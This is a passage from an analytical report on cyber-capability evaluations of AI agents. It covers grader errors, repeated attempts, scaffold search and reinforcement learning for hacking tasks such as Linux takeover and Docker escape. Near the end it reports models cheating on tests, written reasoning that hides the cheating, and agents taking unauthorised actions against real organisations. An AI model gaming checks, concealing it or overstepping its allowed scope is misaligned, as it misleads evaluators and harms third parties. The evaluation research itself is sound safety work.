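McFadyen and colleagues could not make this comparison for cyber because they reused earlier AISI data on 71 CTFs and the corporate cyber range, where the agents always learned whether they had succeeded. If cyber tasks resemble command-line and software work, telling agents whether they are correct might add only a few points. But this is a guess from related benchmarks, and some cyber tasks give the agent much less information, since a failed attack on a hardened server may return nothing.

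Even when the model received no feedback, the researchers gave it credit if any of its submissions was correct. Both groups therefore had a perfect selector after the attempt, and the experiment measured only the grader's value as a guide during it. When the researchers instead counted only the first or last submission, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

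A second study, also outside cyber, fills this gap. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave three models five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. In one version, the model had to choose its best attempt or rely on its last one. In the other, the task's tests identified any attempt that worked. A single attempt succeeded about 68% of the time.

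| How the agent used five attempts | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five in a row, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Revising the scaffold for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| Revising one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |

When the agent made five separate attempts, using the tests to pick one scored almost ten points higher than letting the model choose. Letting the agent read its previous attempt and the test result before trying again added another five points. Without tests, retrying this way barely improved on a single attempt. This is good evidence that the grader matters, and that most of its value comes from recognising successful attempts.

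Ordinary users of a command-line agent usually have no hidden tests to pick out the correct attempt, so only the evaluator can reach the 82%. A cyber attacker can see whether an attack worked, and so could come closer to that figure if able to fail four times first.

### Larger budgets without a grader

McFadyen and colleagues found that extra computing power often helps even without a grader, which weakens the case for treating cyber separately. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.4 points without feedback and 11.9 with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 8.3 points without feedback and 15.5 with it.

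The exam result needs care because a model that submits a dozen different answers gets full credit if one is right, even though a user without the answer key couldn't tell which. This is less of a problem for the mathematics result, since models usually got most of their gain within about three submissions and could run code to test their ideas. But that result comes from only 12 problems and varies a lot from model to model.

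On the two software benchmarks, performance rose by about 25% when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Going beyond the largest budgets in common use, which were already generous, added little with or without feedback. By contrast, all ten models AISI tested on CTFs were still improving at 50 million tokens.

HealthBench was the exception. All six models levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added less than one point. AISI concludes that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak. HealthBench, which tests medical advice, is also the task most like the written biology tests, because a model judge marks free text against a rubric that experts wrote.

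The medical result could also reflect the test itself. The models had no tools, and McFadyen and colleagues say the models may have lacked the knowledge or the judge may have been unable to recognise better answers. When the researchers had two stronger models re-mark some of the answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.78.

The judge matters even more when a model gets several separate attempts. With the same total budget, the HealthBench score was 50% for one long attempt and 78% for ten short ones, the largest such gain on any of the five benchmarks. Some of that gain probably comes from poor answers that the judge passed by mistake. The researchers argue that marking errors can't explain it, because the judge was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. Those errors would cancel out in an average, but pass@10 counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, so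 one generous mark is enough. If 5% of poor answers passed by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a model that gave ten poor answers would still pass about 40% of the time.

On command-line, software and mathematics tasks, ten short attempts beat one long attempt by only three to six points, and for some of the newest models one long attempt was better. This weakens one part of the argument that cyber capabilities are easier to elicit, which is that attackers gain a great deal from resetting and retrying. A capable agent may now do most of its searching within a single attempt.

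None of these studies includes a test of dangerous biology or persuasion, but they do show that larger budgets help in mathematics and software as well as in cyber. In all three fields, an agent can act, see what happened and correct itself. The same may be true of a biology task done entirely at a computer, but a laboratory experiment or a conversation with a voter gives an agent far fewer chances to find out that it was wrong.

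### Whether a better scaffold works on unseen tasks

Scaffold search could achieve more than another attempt at the same task, because a good scaffold might help on every later target. The best cyber result so far doesn't test this. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold while it attacks a single target. After each failure, a model summarises the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and scores the progress from 0 to 100. The system keeps the most promising versions of the scaffold, makes several edited copies of each and tries again, for up to 16 attempts per target.

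One study tested four open models on CTFs, practice break-ins and known vulnerabilities in real software. Giving the original agent 16 attempts instead of 4 added only 1.4 points on average. An agent that rewrote its own scaffold scored 13.6 points higher than the original did with 16 attempts, and used 17.5% fewer tokens. It also beat the best human-designed agents by 14 points on average, but those had only four attempts each. The original scaffold was deliberately basic, so some of the gain may come from adding features an expert would have included from the start.

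The exact flag check did little to guide the search. It ended the search when an attempt worked, but until then every version had failed, and the search used the model's own progress scores to choose which ones to keep. Fan and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no check permits retries and early stopping but doesn't show how to improve after a failure. A similar search might therefore work in a field with no exact check, if the agent's failures were informative and someone could eventually recognise a success.

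Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that revising a scaffold for each task did slightly worse than showing the agent its last failure. This difference may come from the tasks. Repeated attempts still helped on their command-line tasks, and a basic scaffold was enough for most of them. Fan and colleagues used harder targets, where repeated attempts had stopped helping. Wang and colleagues also found large gains from revising scaffolds in unfamiliar video games, where the agent gets detailed feedback throughout. A cyber range, with its long sequence of visible steps, may be more like those games than like a CTF.

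There is little evidence on whether search against an automatic grader improves performance on unseen cyber tasks. Wei and colleagues found scaffolds that beat the original on their test tasks, but the test and development tasks came from the same high-school competition. The reported score is also the best average among the scaffolds they tried.

Fan and colleagues tested transfer between targets only with an existing method, not with their own system. The method collects lessons from many targets in one shared playbook. By their figures, an agent with the playbook scored about two points lower on average than the original agent when each had four attempts. The playbook helped in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Lessons about one target seem to transfer poorly to others, at least in this form.

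Wang and colleagues tested directly, outside cyber, whether search against an automatic grader raises performance. They searched for a scaffold on 45 command-line tasks, chose the best version with 10 more, and tested it on 34 that the search had not used. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. However, the search was small, and a larger one might do better. At that success rate, a single run over ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points, so the researchers could hardly have told a better scaffold from one that scored well by chance.

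Even a real improvement may not extend what a model can do. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared original and optimised scaffolds over many attempts. On a set of legal questions, the optimised scaffold raised single-attempt success by 25 points, but the gain shrank to 3 points when the model had 64 attempts. The scaffold had mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer. More of the gain remained on tasks in which an agent operates simulated apps. On the hard tasks of this kind, optimised scaffolds raised the share solved within 128 attempts from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

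That extra reliability is useful to an attacker only if it carries over to a new target, and the wider evidence suggests it may not. When Kim and colleagues moved a scaffold to three unfamiliar sets of classification tasks, it produced small single-attempt gains on two but did worse than the original scaffold on all three over 64 attempts. *TransHarness*, another 2026 paper on scaffold search, also found that gains on the original tasks can turn into losses on a new benchmark.

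Researchers could settle the question for cyber by searching on one collection of targets and testing on several others. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) does this for defence, using bugs found by Google's OSS-Fuzz to develop scaffolds for repairing software, then evaluating the scaffolds on 294 tasks from three separate benchmarks. The same design with attack tasks would show how much of a scaffold's improvement carries over to a target that allows an attacker only one attempt.

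## Whether training on graded cyber tasks carries over to harder ones

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so its gains might carry over to new targets better than those from a new scaffold. Researchers use *transfer* to mean improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks. Engineers can build thousands of automatically graded tasks from CTFs and known software bugs, but they have far fewer that end in a working exploit or a long break-in. If training on the plentiful tasks also improves performance on the scarce ones, automatic grading helps with nearly everything an attacker does. Otherwise, the model mainly gets better at the graded tasks.

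### Xiaomi's scores before and after

Xiaomi published the largest relevant result in October 2026. For each cyber task in *MiMo-V2.6*, the agent received a program's source code, a compiled copy it could run and a description of one known bug from OSS-Fuzz. It had to construct an input that made the program crash in the way described. Cyber tasks made up 4% of the training mix, or about 63 of the 1,568 tasks in each batch, so the model trained on at most about 1,900 different cyber tasks over thirty batches.

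Xiaomi's engineers chose bug reproduction partly because they consider it the foundation for developing exploits, gaining extra privileges and solving CTFs. If they are right, training on it should help with all three. They tested the new model, its predecessor and a smaller new model called Flash on four public benchmarks, listed here from most to least similar to the training task.

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Pro | V2.6-Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
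|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a described bug | 40.0 | 94.0 | 95.1 | Not reported |
| SEC Bench Pro | Reproduce complex bugs from reports | 17.7 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Advance through the stages of an exploit | 16.6 | 47.9 | 25.3 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Turn a bug into a working exploit | 0.2 | 17.8 | 6.0 | 30.3 |

CyberGym is almost the same as the training task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the agent gets a program's source code and a description of a bug, and succeeds by producing one input that crashes the faulty version but not the repaired one. Xiaomi considered parts of the benchmark flawed and corrected them using the method behind its own training tasks, which brought the test even closer to the reward. CyberGym also draws on bugs that OSS-Fuzz found, and Xiaomi describes no check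 for overlap with the training set. The score of 94.0 shows that the model learned the trained skill very well, but it isn't evidence that the skill carries over to harder tasks.

The gain shrinks from 54 points on CyberGym to about 18 on ExploitGym. The drop could reflect weaker transfer, the greater difficulty of ExploitGym, which is hard for every model, or both. Comparing V2.6-Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that now has a successor, partly corrects for difficulty. V2.6-Pro reached 84% of Sol's score on SEC Bench Pro, 61% on ExploitBench and 59% on ExploitGym. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, it reached 98%. Xiaomi's model had therefore almost caught up with Sol in programming but was well behind in writing exploits. The correction is rough because OpenAI may have given Sol more training in writing exploits.

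Flash, the smaller of the two new models, has less than a third as many parameters as Pro, yet it did slightly better on CyberGym and almost as well on Xiaomi's in-house test of bug reproduction (77.2 against 80.2). It scored about half as much as Pro on ExploitBench and about a third as much on ExploitGym. These results suggest that training brought both models to a similar level on the graded task, while performance on the harder tasks still depended on how capable the model was in other ways.

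### What else changed between the two models

Xiaomi reports no training run without the cyber tasks, so nobody can tell how much those tasks contributed. Scores also rose steeply on tasks that have little to do with security. DeepSWE went from 19.0 to 71.9, and Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, went from 1.5 to 34.9. A model that improved this much at reading code and using a command line would probably get better at finding and exploiting bugs even without cyber training.

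Much of the improvement also came before reinforcement learning began. V2.6-Pro already scored 58.4 on DeepSWE when that stage began and 72.6 when it ended. About three quarters of its lead over V2.5-Pro came from earlier work, which included a new round of training on agents' records and a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. Xiaomi's chart shows the score on its in-house cyber test rising during reinforcement learning, but there is no such chart for the exploit benchmarks. The final scores also come after another stage, in which the model learned from several specialised models.

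If most of the cyber gains came from programming practice, that would still support the idea that graded training transfers, but the transfer would be from coding to cyber. Coding made up 68% of Xiaomi's tasks, and programs can check much of that work. Any developer who trains a model to program well would then also be training it to hack, perhaps without meaning to. Much of the optimisation would already have happened before evaluators started, as may have been the case with gpt-oss.

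A smaller experiment in the same report separates the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's engineers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on records produced by MiMo, about 14% of which came from cyber tasks. This raised its score on a small in-house test of bug reproduction from 5.7 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 tasks, all of them cyber, then raised the score to 47.0. Training against the grader clearly helped, but the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and Xiaomi reports no exploit scores for this model.

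### A small model trained to take over Linux machines

Normann and colleagues tested transfer more carefully in a study first published in March 2026 and since revised. They trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to hack Linux systems. They first had it imitate 2,000 successful attempts by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger open-weight model, and then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded verified success.

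The practice machines covered ten families of weakness. Ten of the final test's 12 scenarios belonged to those families, but the researchers kept the test's passwords, file names and programs out of the training data. Each model attempted every scenario ten times, for 120 runs per model. A run could last up to 60 rounds, each consisting of one reply from the model and the commands it issued, but the main score counts only successes within the first 20 rounds.

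| Model | Success within 20 rounds | Running cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $0.004 |
| Qwen3 4B after imitation | 79.2% | $0.003 |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | 93.3% | $0.002 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $0.029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | $0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $0.176 |

The trained model came close to Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model when the researchers ran the tests, at about one eightieth of the cost per success. With only five rounds, it did better than Opus, at 78.3% against 66.7%. It compares less well with its teacher, which succeeded more often and cost only about twice as much. The small model's main practical advantage is that it runs on one consumer graphics card. Its $121 training cost excludes collecting the teacher's attempts, tuning and discarded versions.

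Imitation raised the success rate by about 38 percentage points and reinforcement learning by about 14. The grader contributed to both gains, because the researchers also used it to remove the teacher's failed attempts from the imitation data. Reinforcement learning produced 17 more successes in the 120 runs, 11 of them in two scenarios. In those two, the model had already learned a suitable approach but often ran out of rounds.

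The model succeeded in all 100 runs on new machines with familiar weaknesses. It did far worse on a family of tasks that the researchers had withheld from training, in which it had to escape from a Docker container, a sealed-off environment for running software. It failed all ten runs after imitation and succeeded in two after reinforcement learning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every failed run, the model noticed the weakness but could not complete the escape.

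Claude and Gemma 4 31B both solved the Docker scenario ten times out of ten without this training. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model knew too little about Docker. That supports the view that missing knowledge can limit a model however good the grader is. But one withheld family is a small sample, and a different family might have been easier to work out from the other ten.

More training against the grader eventually made the models worse on unfamiliar machines. The researchers tried four versions of the reward and tested each model on held-out practice machines. Success on these peaked at 87% to 90% after 200 to 400 steps, then fell to between 75% and 87% by step 1,000, while success on the training machines stayed high. A bonus for finishing in fewer rounds made the decline steeper, and agents trained with it often tried familiar exploits before checking for any sign that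 they would work. The grader was exact throughout, so the decline came from overfitting to the training machines.

### Reinforcement learning on CTFs

At least two groups applied verifiable rewards to interactive security tasks in 2025, although Normann and colleagues believed nobody had done so before them. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) generated 5,000 code-breaking puzzles of 50 types and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on only the easy ones. They left out the hard puzzles because the model found flags in them so rarely that it learned to collect small rewards for correct formatting and stopped attempting them.

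The trained models solved about 90% of new easy puzzles within eight attempts. The researchers report two scores for the untrained model, 10% and 35%. The 10% comes from a test that included harder puzzles, so the gain from training is probably closer to 55 percentage points than 80.

Transfer was much weaker. On 120 general CTFs from picoCTF, a competition for students, the gain was between 1 and 11 points, depending on whether the model had received hints during training. The best versions solved 18%, or about 22 tasks. But 95 of the 120 tasks came with files that the agent couldn't handle properly, which left only 25 that suited it, so missing tools may have hidden some of the transfer. The version trained without hints was the most consistent on the code-breaking puzzles but gained the least on picoCTF.

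In *unix-ctf*, Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2026) generated tasks in which an agent must find flags hidden with 155 different features of Unix-like operating systems. They hid eight flags in each environment so that an attempt could earn partial credit and fewer groups of attempts would all score the same. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 11.6% to 43.6% on a held-out test of 15 skills. On InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF tasks, training changed which tasks the model could solve. Its success rate on forensics tasks rose by 33 percentage points, and it solved 32 tasks in total. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that GPT-4 solved 40 in the benchmark's original 2023 test, so the trained model's result on ordinary CTFs was still modest despite its large gain on the trained skills.

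The best evidence of transfer to harder tasks comes from *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages and tested it on two benchmarks it had not trained on. In the first stage, the model predicted each step of more than 500 expert walkthroughs of practice break-ins, and a program rewarded it for matching the expert's command. In the second, it attempted InterCode-CTF tasks, with the largest reward for capturing the flag. The test benchmarks were Cybench, which contains 40 CTFs from professional-level competitions, and AutoPenBench, which has 33 break-in tasks, some based on real vulnerabilities.

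| Training | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) | AutoPenBench tasks solved (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Walkthroughs, by imitation alone | 3 | 1 |
| Walkthroughs, by reinforcement learning | 5 | 3 |
| CTFs only | 4 | 3 |
| Walkthroughs, then CTFs, both by reinforcement learning | 6 | 8 |

These counts allow three tries at each task. The rise from one to eight on AutoPenBench is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from three to six on Cybench could be. The CTF stage helped an untrained model solve only one more Cybench task and two more AutoPenBench tasks, but it helped a model that had already learned from the walkthroughs solve five more AutoPenBench tasks. This suggests that practice on tasks graded by a flag check is most useful once a model has some relevant knowledge. Kong and colleagues don't describe checking whether the walkthroughs overlap with the test tasks, so some of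 the gain could come from familiar material.

Outside hacking, *Minerva* reports a broader gain in analysing cyber threats. Across four models and 12 benchmarks, standard reinforcement learning raised the average score by 11.5 points. A version that also taught the model to explain the right answer on tasks it kept failing raised it by 15.8. Some of the benchmarks differed from the training tasks, but the average combines them with more familiar ones. Labelling a threat report is also very different from carrying out an attack.

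### Why these gains are larger than those for gpt-oss

OpenAI's cyber training barely changed gpt-oss-120b's score on professional CTFs, while most of these studies report gains of 15 points or more. Differences in how much the test differed from the training tasks, the model's initial skill, the number of training tasks and the model's size could explain this.

| Model | Graded training tasks | Gain on similar tasks | Gain on different or harder tasks |
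|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (Normann) | Generated machines, 10 families | 14 points, mostly familiar families | 0 to 2 runs of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Muzsai) | Easy puzzles from a set of 5,000 | Probably about 55 points | 1 to 11 points |
| Qwen3-8B (Bradway) | Generated tasks, 155 techniques | 32 points | Mixed |
| 8B model (Kong) | Walkthroughs and student CTFs | Not reported | 7.5 points on Cybench, 21 on AutoPenBench |
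| 9B model (Xiaomi) | About 1,000 known bugs | 16 points | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b (Wallace) | 264 high-school, collegiate and other CTFs | Not reported | Slight, within the margin of error |

The similarity between the training and test tasks explains the most about the size of the gains. Nearly all the large gains in the table come from tests that resemble the training tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested on harder CTFs than they trained on, so their result belongs among the smaller gains on different or harder tasks. The closest comparison is Kong and colleagues' CTF-only model, which was also trained on student CTFs and tested on professional ones. It solved one more task out of 40, a gain of 2.5 points, which is also too small to distinguish from chance. The main exception to this pattern is AutoPenBench, where the gain depended on the walkthroughs as well as the flags.

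Starting skill also matters, because the small models were partly learning basic agent skills. Muzsai and colleagues tracked each part of the reward during training. The share of attempts whose code ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, mostly in the first 30 steps, and the share with a correctly formatted answer rose from about 40% to nearly 80% within 50 steps. The share that found the flag rose more slowly, from 10% to 30%. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss to use tools and follow formats, so it could not make the same easy gains.

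Normann and colleagues similarly found that shortening the instructions cut the untrained model's success rate from 42% to 22%, while the fully trained model's rate stayed at around 90%. An untrained model that depends so heavily on its prompt has more to gain from any kind of elicitation.

The number of tasks is a weaker explanation. OpenAI had only 264 CTFs, while Normann and colleagues trained on up to 3,000 generated machines, but small sets have worked elsewhere. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* reports that the CTF-Dojo project fine-tuned agents on just 486 successful attempts and raised their scores by up to 11.6 points. A large number of tasks also doesn't guarantee variety. A generator can produce endless machines with new passwords and file names, but if they all come from ten families, the model may still fail on an eleventh. The number of families therefore probably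 matters more for transfer than the number of machines.

Model size alone explains little of how much models improved. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's cyber scores rose sharply between versions even though it has about a trillion parameters, nearly nine times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Small models gained more in these studies mainly because they started with less skill. The difference between Pro and Flash on the exploit benchmarks suggests that size may matter more for transfer.

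Overall, the evidence suggests that training against a cyber grader reliably improves performance on the graded task and similar ones, while gains on harder or unfamiliar tasks are smaller and depend more on what the model already knows. Wallace and colleagues' result is weak evidence about what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker can choose training tasks that resemble the intended target. For example, someone who wants administrator rights on badly configured Linux machines doesn't need a model that can also escape from Docker. An evaluator who trains a model only on general CTFs could miss a dangerous skill that a few thousand more relevant tasks would have brought out.

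Researchers could now measure transfer directly, because Xiaomi has published its 9-billion-parameter model, the roughly 1,000 cyber tasks and the training software. A team could train one copy of the model on the cyber tasks and another on an equal amount of ordinary coding, then test both on tasks that require an exploit. ExploitGym may be too hard for this comparison. Even Flash, with 310 billion parameters, scored only 6.0, so both small models could score near zero. SEC Bench Pro, or a benchmark like ExploitBench that measures progress through several stages, would be more likely to reveal a difference.

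## Whether passing an automatic check shows a dangerous capability

Xiaomi's model scored 94.0 on CyberGym but only 17.8 on ExploitGym, so what a cyber score means depends heavily on what the grader checks. A high score can mislead if the grader passes wrong answers, if the model found a shortcut, or if the task leaves out something a real attacker would have to do. Evaluators can catch wrong answers and shortcuts by examining the model's work more closely, but they can't learn what the task left out that way.

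### Errors in the grader

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks, each built around a known bug in real software. Its grader passes an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

This comparison shows that the two versions behave differently, but not which bug caused the crash. If developers fixed several bugs between the two versions, an input that triggers the wrong one can still pass the check. If the repair missed one route to the intended bug, a correct input can crash both versions and fail the check. Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed repaired versions, identified 18 incomplete repairs among the cases, and replaced those versions with fully repaired ones.

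*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reports that many faults remained. A language model inspected every task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the two rounds disagreed. Ding and Wu judged 338 tasks (22.4%) inconsistent. In 205 of these, the repaired version still contained a bug that fitted the description. In another 110, the description and the repair both concerned a different bug from the one in the original crash report.

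Ding and Wu also examined the final answers from one complete run by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| What the final answer did | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the intended bug | 1,187 | 20 |
| Triggered a different bug | 89 | 124 |
| Crashed the program, cause unclear | 10 | 5 |
| Did not crash the old version, or no answer | 0 | 72 |

Counting only the intended bugs lowers the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. Wrong rejections were rarer, at 20 or fewer. These figures from the audit of the program grader are provisional, because a language model judged almost all the cases that a simple comparison of crash reports could not settle, and nobody has independently checked its verdicts.

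Whether the 89 wrong passes matter depends on what the check is meant to show. The inputs did trigger real bugs, and an attacker rarely cares which bug lets them in. But *MiMo-V2.6* notes that triggering any bug is easier than triggering a specified one, since a complex program can have dozens of reachable crashes.

Xiaomi's engineers rejected the before-and-after comparison for this reason. Their grader accepts an input only if it causes the same type of crash as the original, in the same place in the project's code. The grader doesn't use the repaired version, so incomplete repairs and unrelated fixes can't affect the result. The engineers wrote each task description from the same crash report, so the agent knows which crash to aim for.

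The stricter rule can wrongly reject a crash, because one bug can cause different crashes, and can wrongly accept one, because two bugs can crash the same function. Of the 1,187 correct passes in the GLM-5.3 run, an automatic comparison failed to match 405 to the original crash report. That comparison was stricter than Xiaomi's, and the agent had not been told which crash to produce, so Xiaomi's rule would probably reject far fewer. It is still reasonable to accept some wrong rejections in exchange for fewer wrong passes, which do more harm in selection.

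### How optimisation magnifies small errors

Wrong passes made up only 7% of GLM-5.3's passes because the model usually triggered the right bug. By Ding and Wu's counts, the grader passed 89 of the 285 final answers that clearly missed the intended bug, or 31%. If a model were right only 5% of the time and the grader still passed 31% of wrong answers, the formula for an imperfect selector implies that 14% of the model's passes would be correct. A weaker model might produce fewer crashes, which would lower the 31%, but wrong answers would still make up a larger share of its passes as tasks got harder.

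Repeated attempts can make even a much better grader misleading. Suppose a grader passes 2% of wrong attempts and every correct one, and a model truly succeeds once in a thousand attempts:

| Independent attempts per task | Tasks truly solved | Tasks counted as solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 19% |
| 100 | 10% | 88% |

An evaluator who looked only at the last column would conclude that extra computing power had brought out a strong ability. Real errors are less evenly spread. In tasks whose description and repair pointed to the wrong bug, 40% of GLM-5.3's passes were wrong, compared with 3.7% in tasks with no known fault. More attempts would therefore inflate the results greatly on some tasks and barely on others. Training on the faulty tasks would be worse, because the model would be rewarded repeatedly for triggering the wrong bug.

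### Shortcuts

A model can also pass an automatic check without using the skill the task is meant to test. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked tried to cheat in its cyber tests. AISI defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. The definition does not require intent to deceive, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

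AISI used a language model to count cheating by reading each attempt's full record of reasoning and actions. Staff refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating they had found by hand. It still misses some cases, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 attempts for each of five models. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its attempts, which would be 67 of 475.

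These figures cover attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to their knowledge no successful cheating has inflated a published score. The finding therefore doesn't show how much higher the scores would have been without that review.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the centre's past test records for cheating. They found that models had cheated successfully in at least 0.3% of attempts on the Cybench CTFs and at least 4.8% of attempts on an in-house test of attacks on known software flaws. The second figure is larger than many of the gains that elicitation studies report.

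The effect can be much larger on long tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The tasks were not cyber tasks, but the estimates show that the result of automatic grading can depend heavily on how evaluators treat cheating.

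Some shortcuts are weaker evidence of danger than others. A model that finds a published solution hasn't shown that it could attack a target nobody has solved. Breaking into a system outside the task's scope is against the rules, but it may also demonstrate real hacking skill. Evaluators should count both as failures when measuring the intended skill, and record the break-in separately.

Published solutions are easier to guard against, at least in part. Wallace and colleagues searched several times with OpenAI's o3 for websites that held solutions or source code for their CTFs, and blocked those sites. They also blocked pages that contained a task's flag and, in most cases, its name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

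*MiMo-V2.6* describes further precautions that Xiaomi took for coding tasks. Engineers removed files that might reveal a solution, restricted network access and told the model not to look for existing fixes. They then had a separate agent search the environments for shortcuts, and kept closing the gaps until it found no more. During training, confirmed cheating earned no reward and stayed below 2% of attempts. That could still be nearly 500 attempts in a batch of 25,000, and any undetected cheating would have been rewarded.

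Blocking websites doesn't stop a model from using answers from its training data. To test for this, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success at reproducing bugs disclosed before and after its training data ended. They found no significant difference for any of four models, but each comparison included only 88 to 142 newer bugs. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones, a gap that could be due to chance or to some memorization of the answers.

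Grading cyber tasks takes more work than comparing flags. A program can compare two strings in under a second, but someone still has to find out how the model got the string. The models' own accounts don't help much with this. When AISI asked models about their cheating, their answers described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. A monitor can read every attempt in a training run, but people can review only a small share.

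### What the graded task leaves out

Even when a model passes a check without cheating and is graded correctly, it may have completed only part of an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tests of exploitation need finer graders than a check for crashes. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that tests of single skills are not enough because real operations chain many tasks. Irregular supplies evaluations to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in harder tests, but the gap between Xiaomi's CyberGym and ExploitGym scores supports its point.

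Cyber ranges test longer chains of steps. In AISI's simulated attack on a company, the agent must steal data from a protected database. McFadyen and colleagues group the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones, each of which a program can grade. The milestones measure how far the agent got, but not whether a security team would have noticed the attack or whether the data was worth stealing.

| Part of a real attack | Can a program grade it? | What limits the grade |
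|---|---|---|
| Staying hidden | Yes, from the range's logs | How alert the simulated defender is |
| Overcoming a defender | Yes, by counting flags or captured machines | How capable the defender is |
| Succeeding on the only try | Yes, by scoring single attempts | Whether the range punishes mistakes |
| Choosing a target | Partly | Someone must decide what each target is worth |
| Gaining something valuable | Exactly for cryptocurrency, rarely otherwise | How victims and buyers would react |

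A test of stealth is fairly easy to add to a cyber range. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) starts an AI defender 30 minutes before the attacker and measures the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first detection. Software can compute this time from the logs, but the result applies only to that defender. An experienced analyst might easily spot an attack that the AI defender misses, or miss one that it catches.

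Active defenders can greatly reduce an AI attacker's success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker in ranges with and without AI defenders. It captured between 41% and 100% of the flags or machines in undefended ranges, but between 0% and 55% in defended ones. In one military scenario, it captured all 16 machines without defenders and none with them. The researchers work for companies that build security agents and cyber ranges. Some of their defenders also had full administrator access to every machine, which real security teams may not have.

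The attacker's score also depended on which model was defending. In a simulated company, the attacker captured 45% fewer machines when Claude Opus 4.6 defended the network. When a smaller model defended it, the attacker captured 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. To compare attackers, evaluators therefore have to keep the defender fixed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues prefer defenders that improve along with attackers, because the test then stays difficult. But a more dangerous model could then get the same score as an older one because its opponent had also improved.

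An evaluator can measure single-try success with the existing grader by reporting the average result of one attempt instead of pass@k. Building a test in which mistakes have consequences is harder. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, and each step has an independent 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. An agent that carried out every step correctly would still finish only about 19% of its attacks. In a range without alarms or account lockouts, the same agent would score 100%.

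Target choice and the value of the result are much harder to grade. In most tests, the evaluator has already chosen the target. A designer could build a range of machines with different values and score the agent on which ones it reached, but the score would depend on the designer's guesses about those values. Stolen cryptocurrency has a market price, but the payoff from ransomware depends on whether the victim pays. To measure that payoff, an evaluator would need to know how people respond, which is slow and noisy to measure and also makes persuasion hard to test.

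Most of these omissions make a model look more dangerous than it is, because they make the test easier than a real attack. But a range can also exclude routes that would make an attack easier. For example, real attackers often deceive employees, which an agent can't do in a range without people.

### What containment adds to the cost

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models made a total of 122 attempts at cyber-range challenges. AISI gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find the upper limit of what they could do. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

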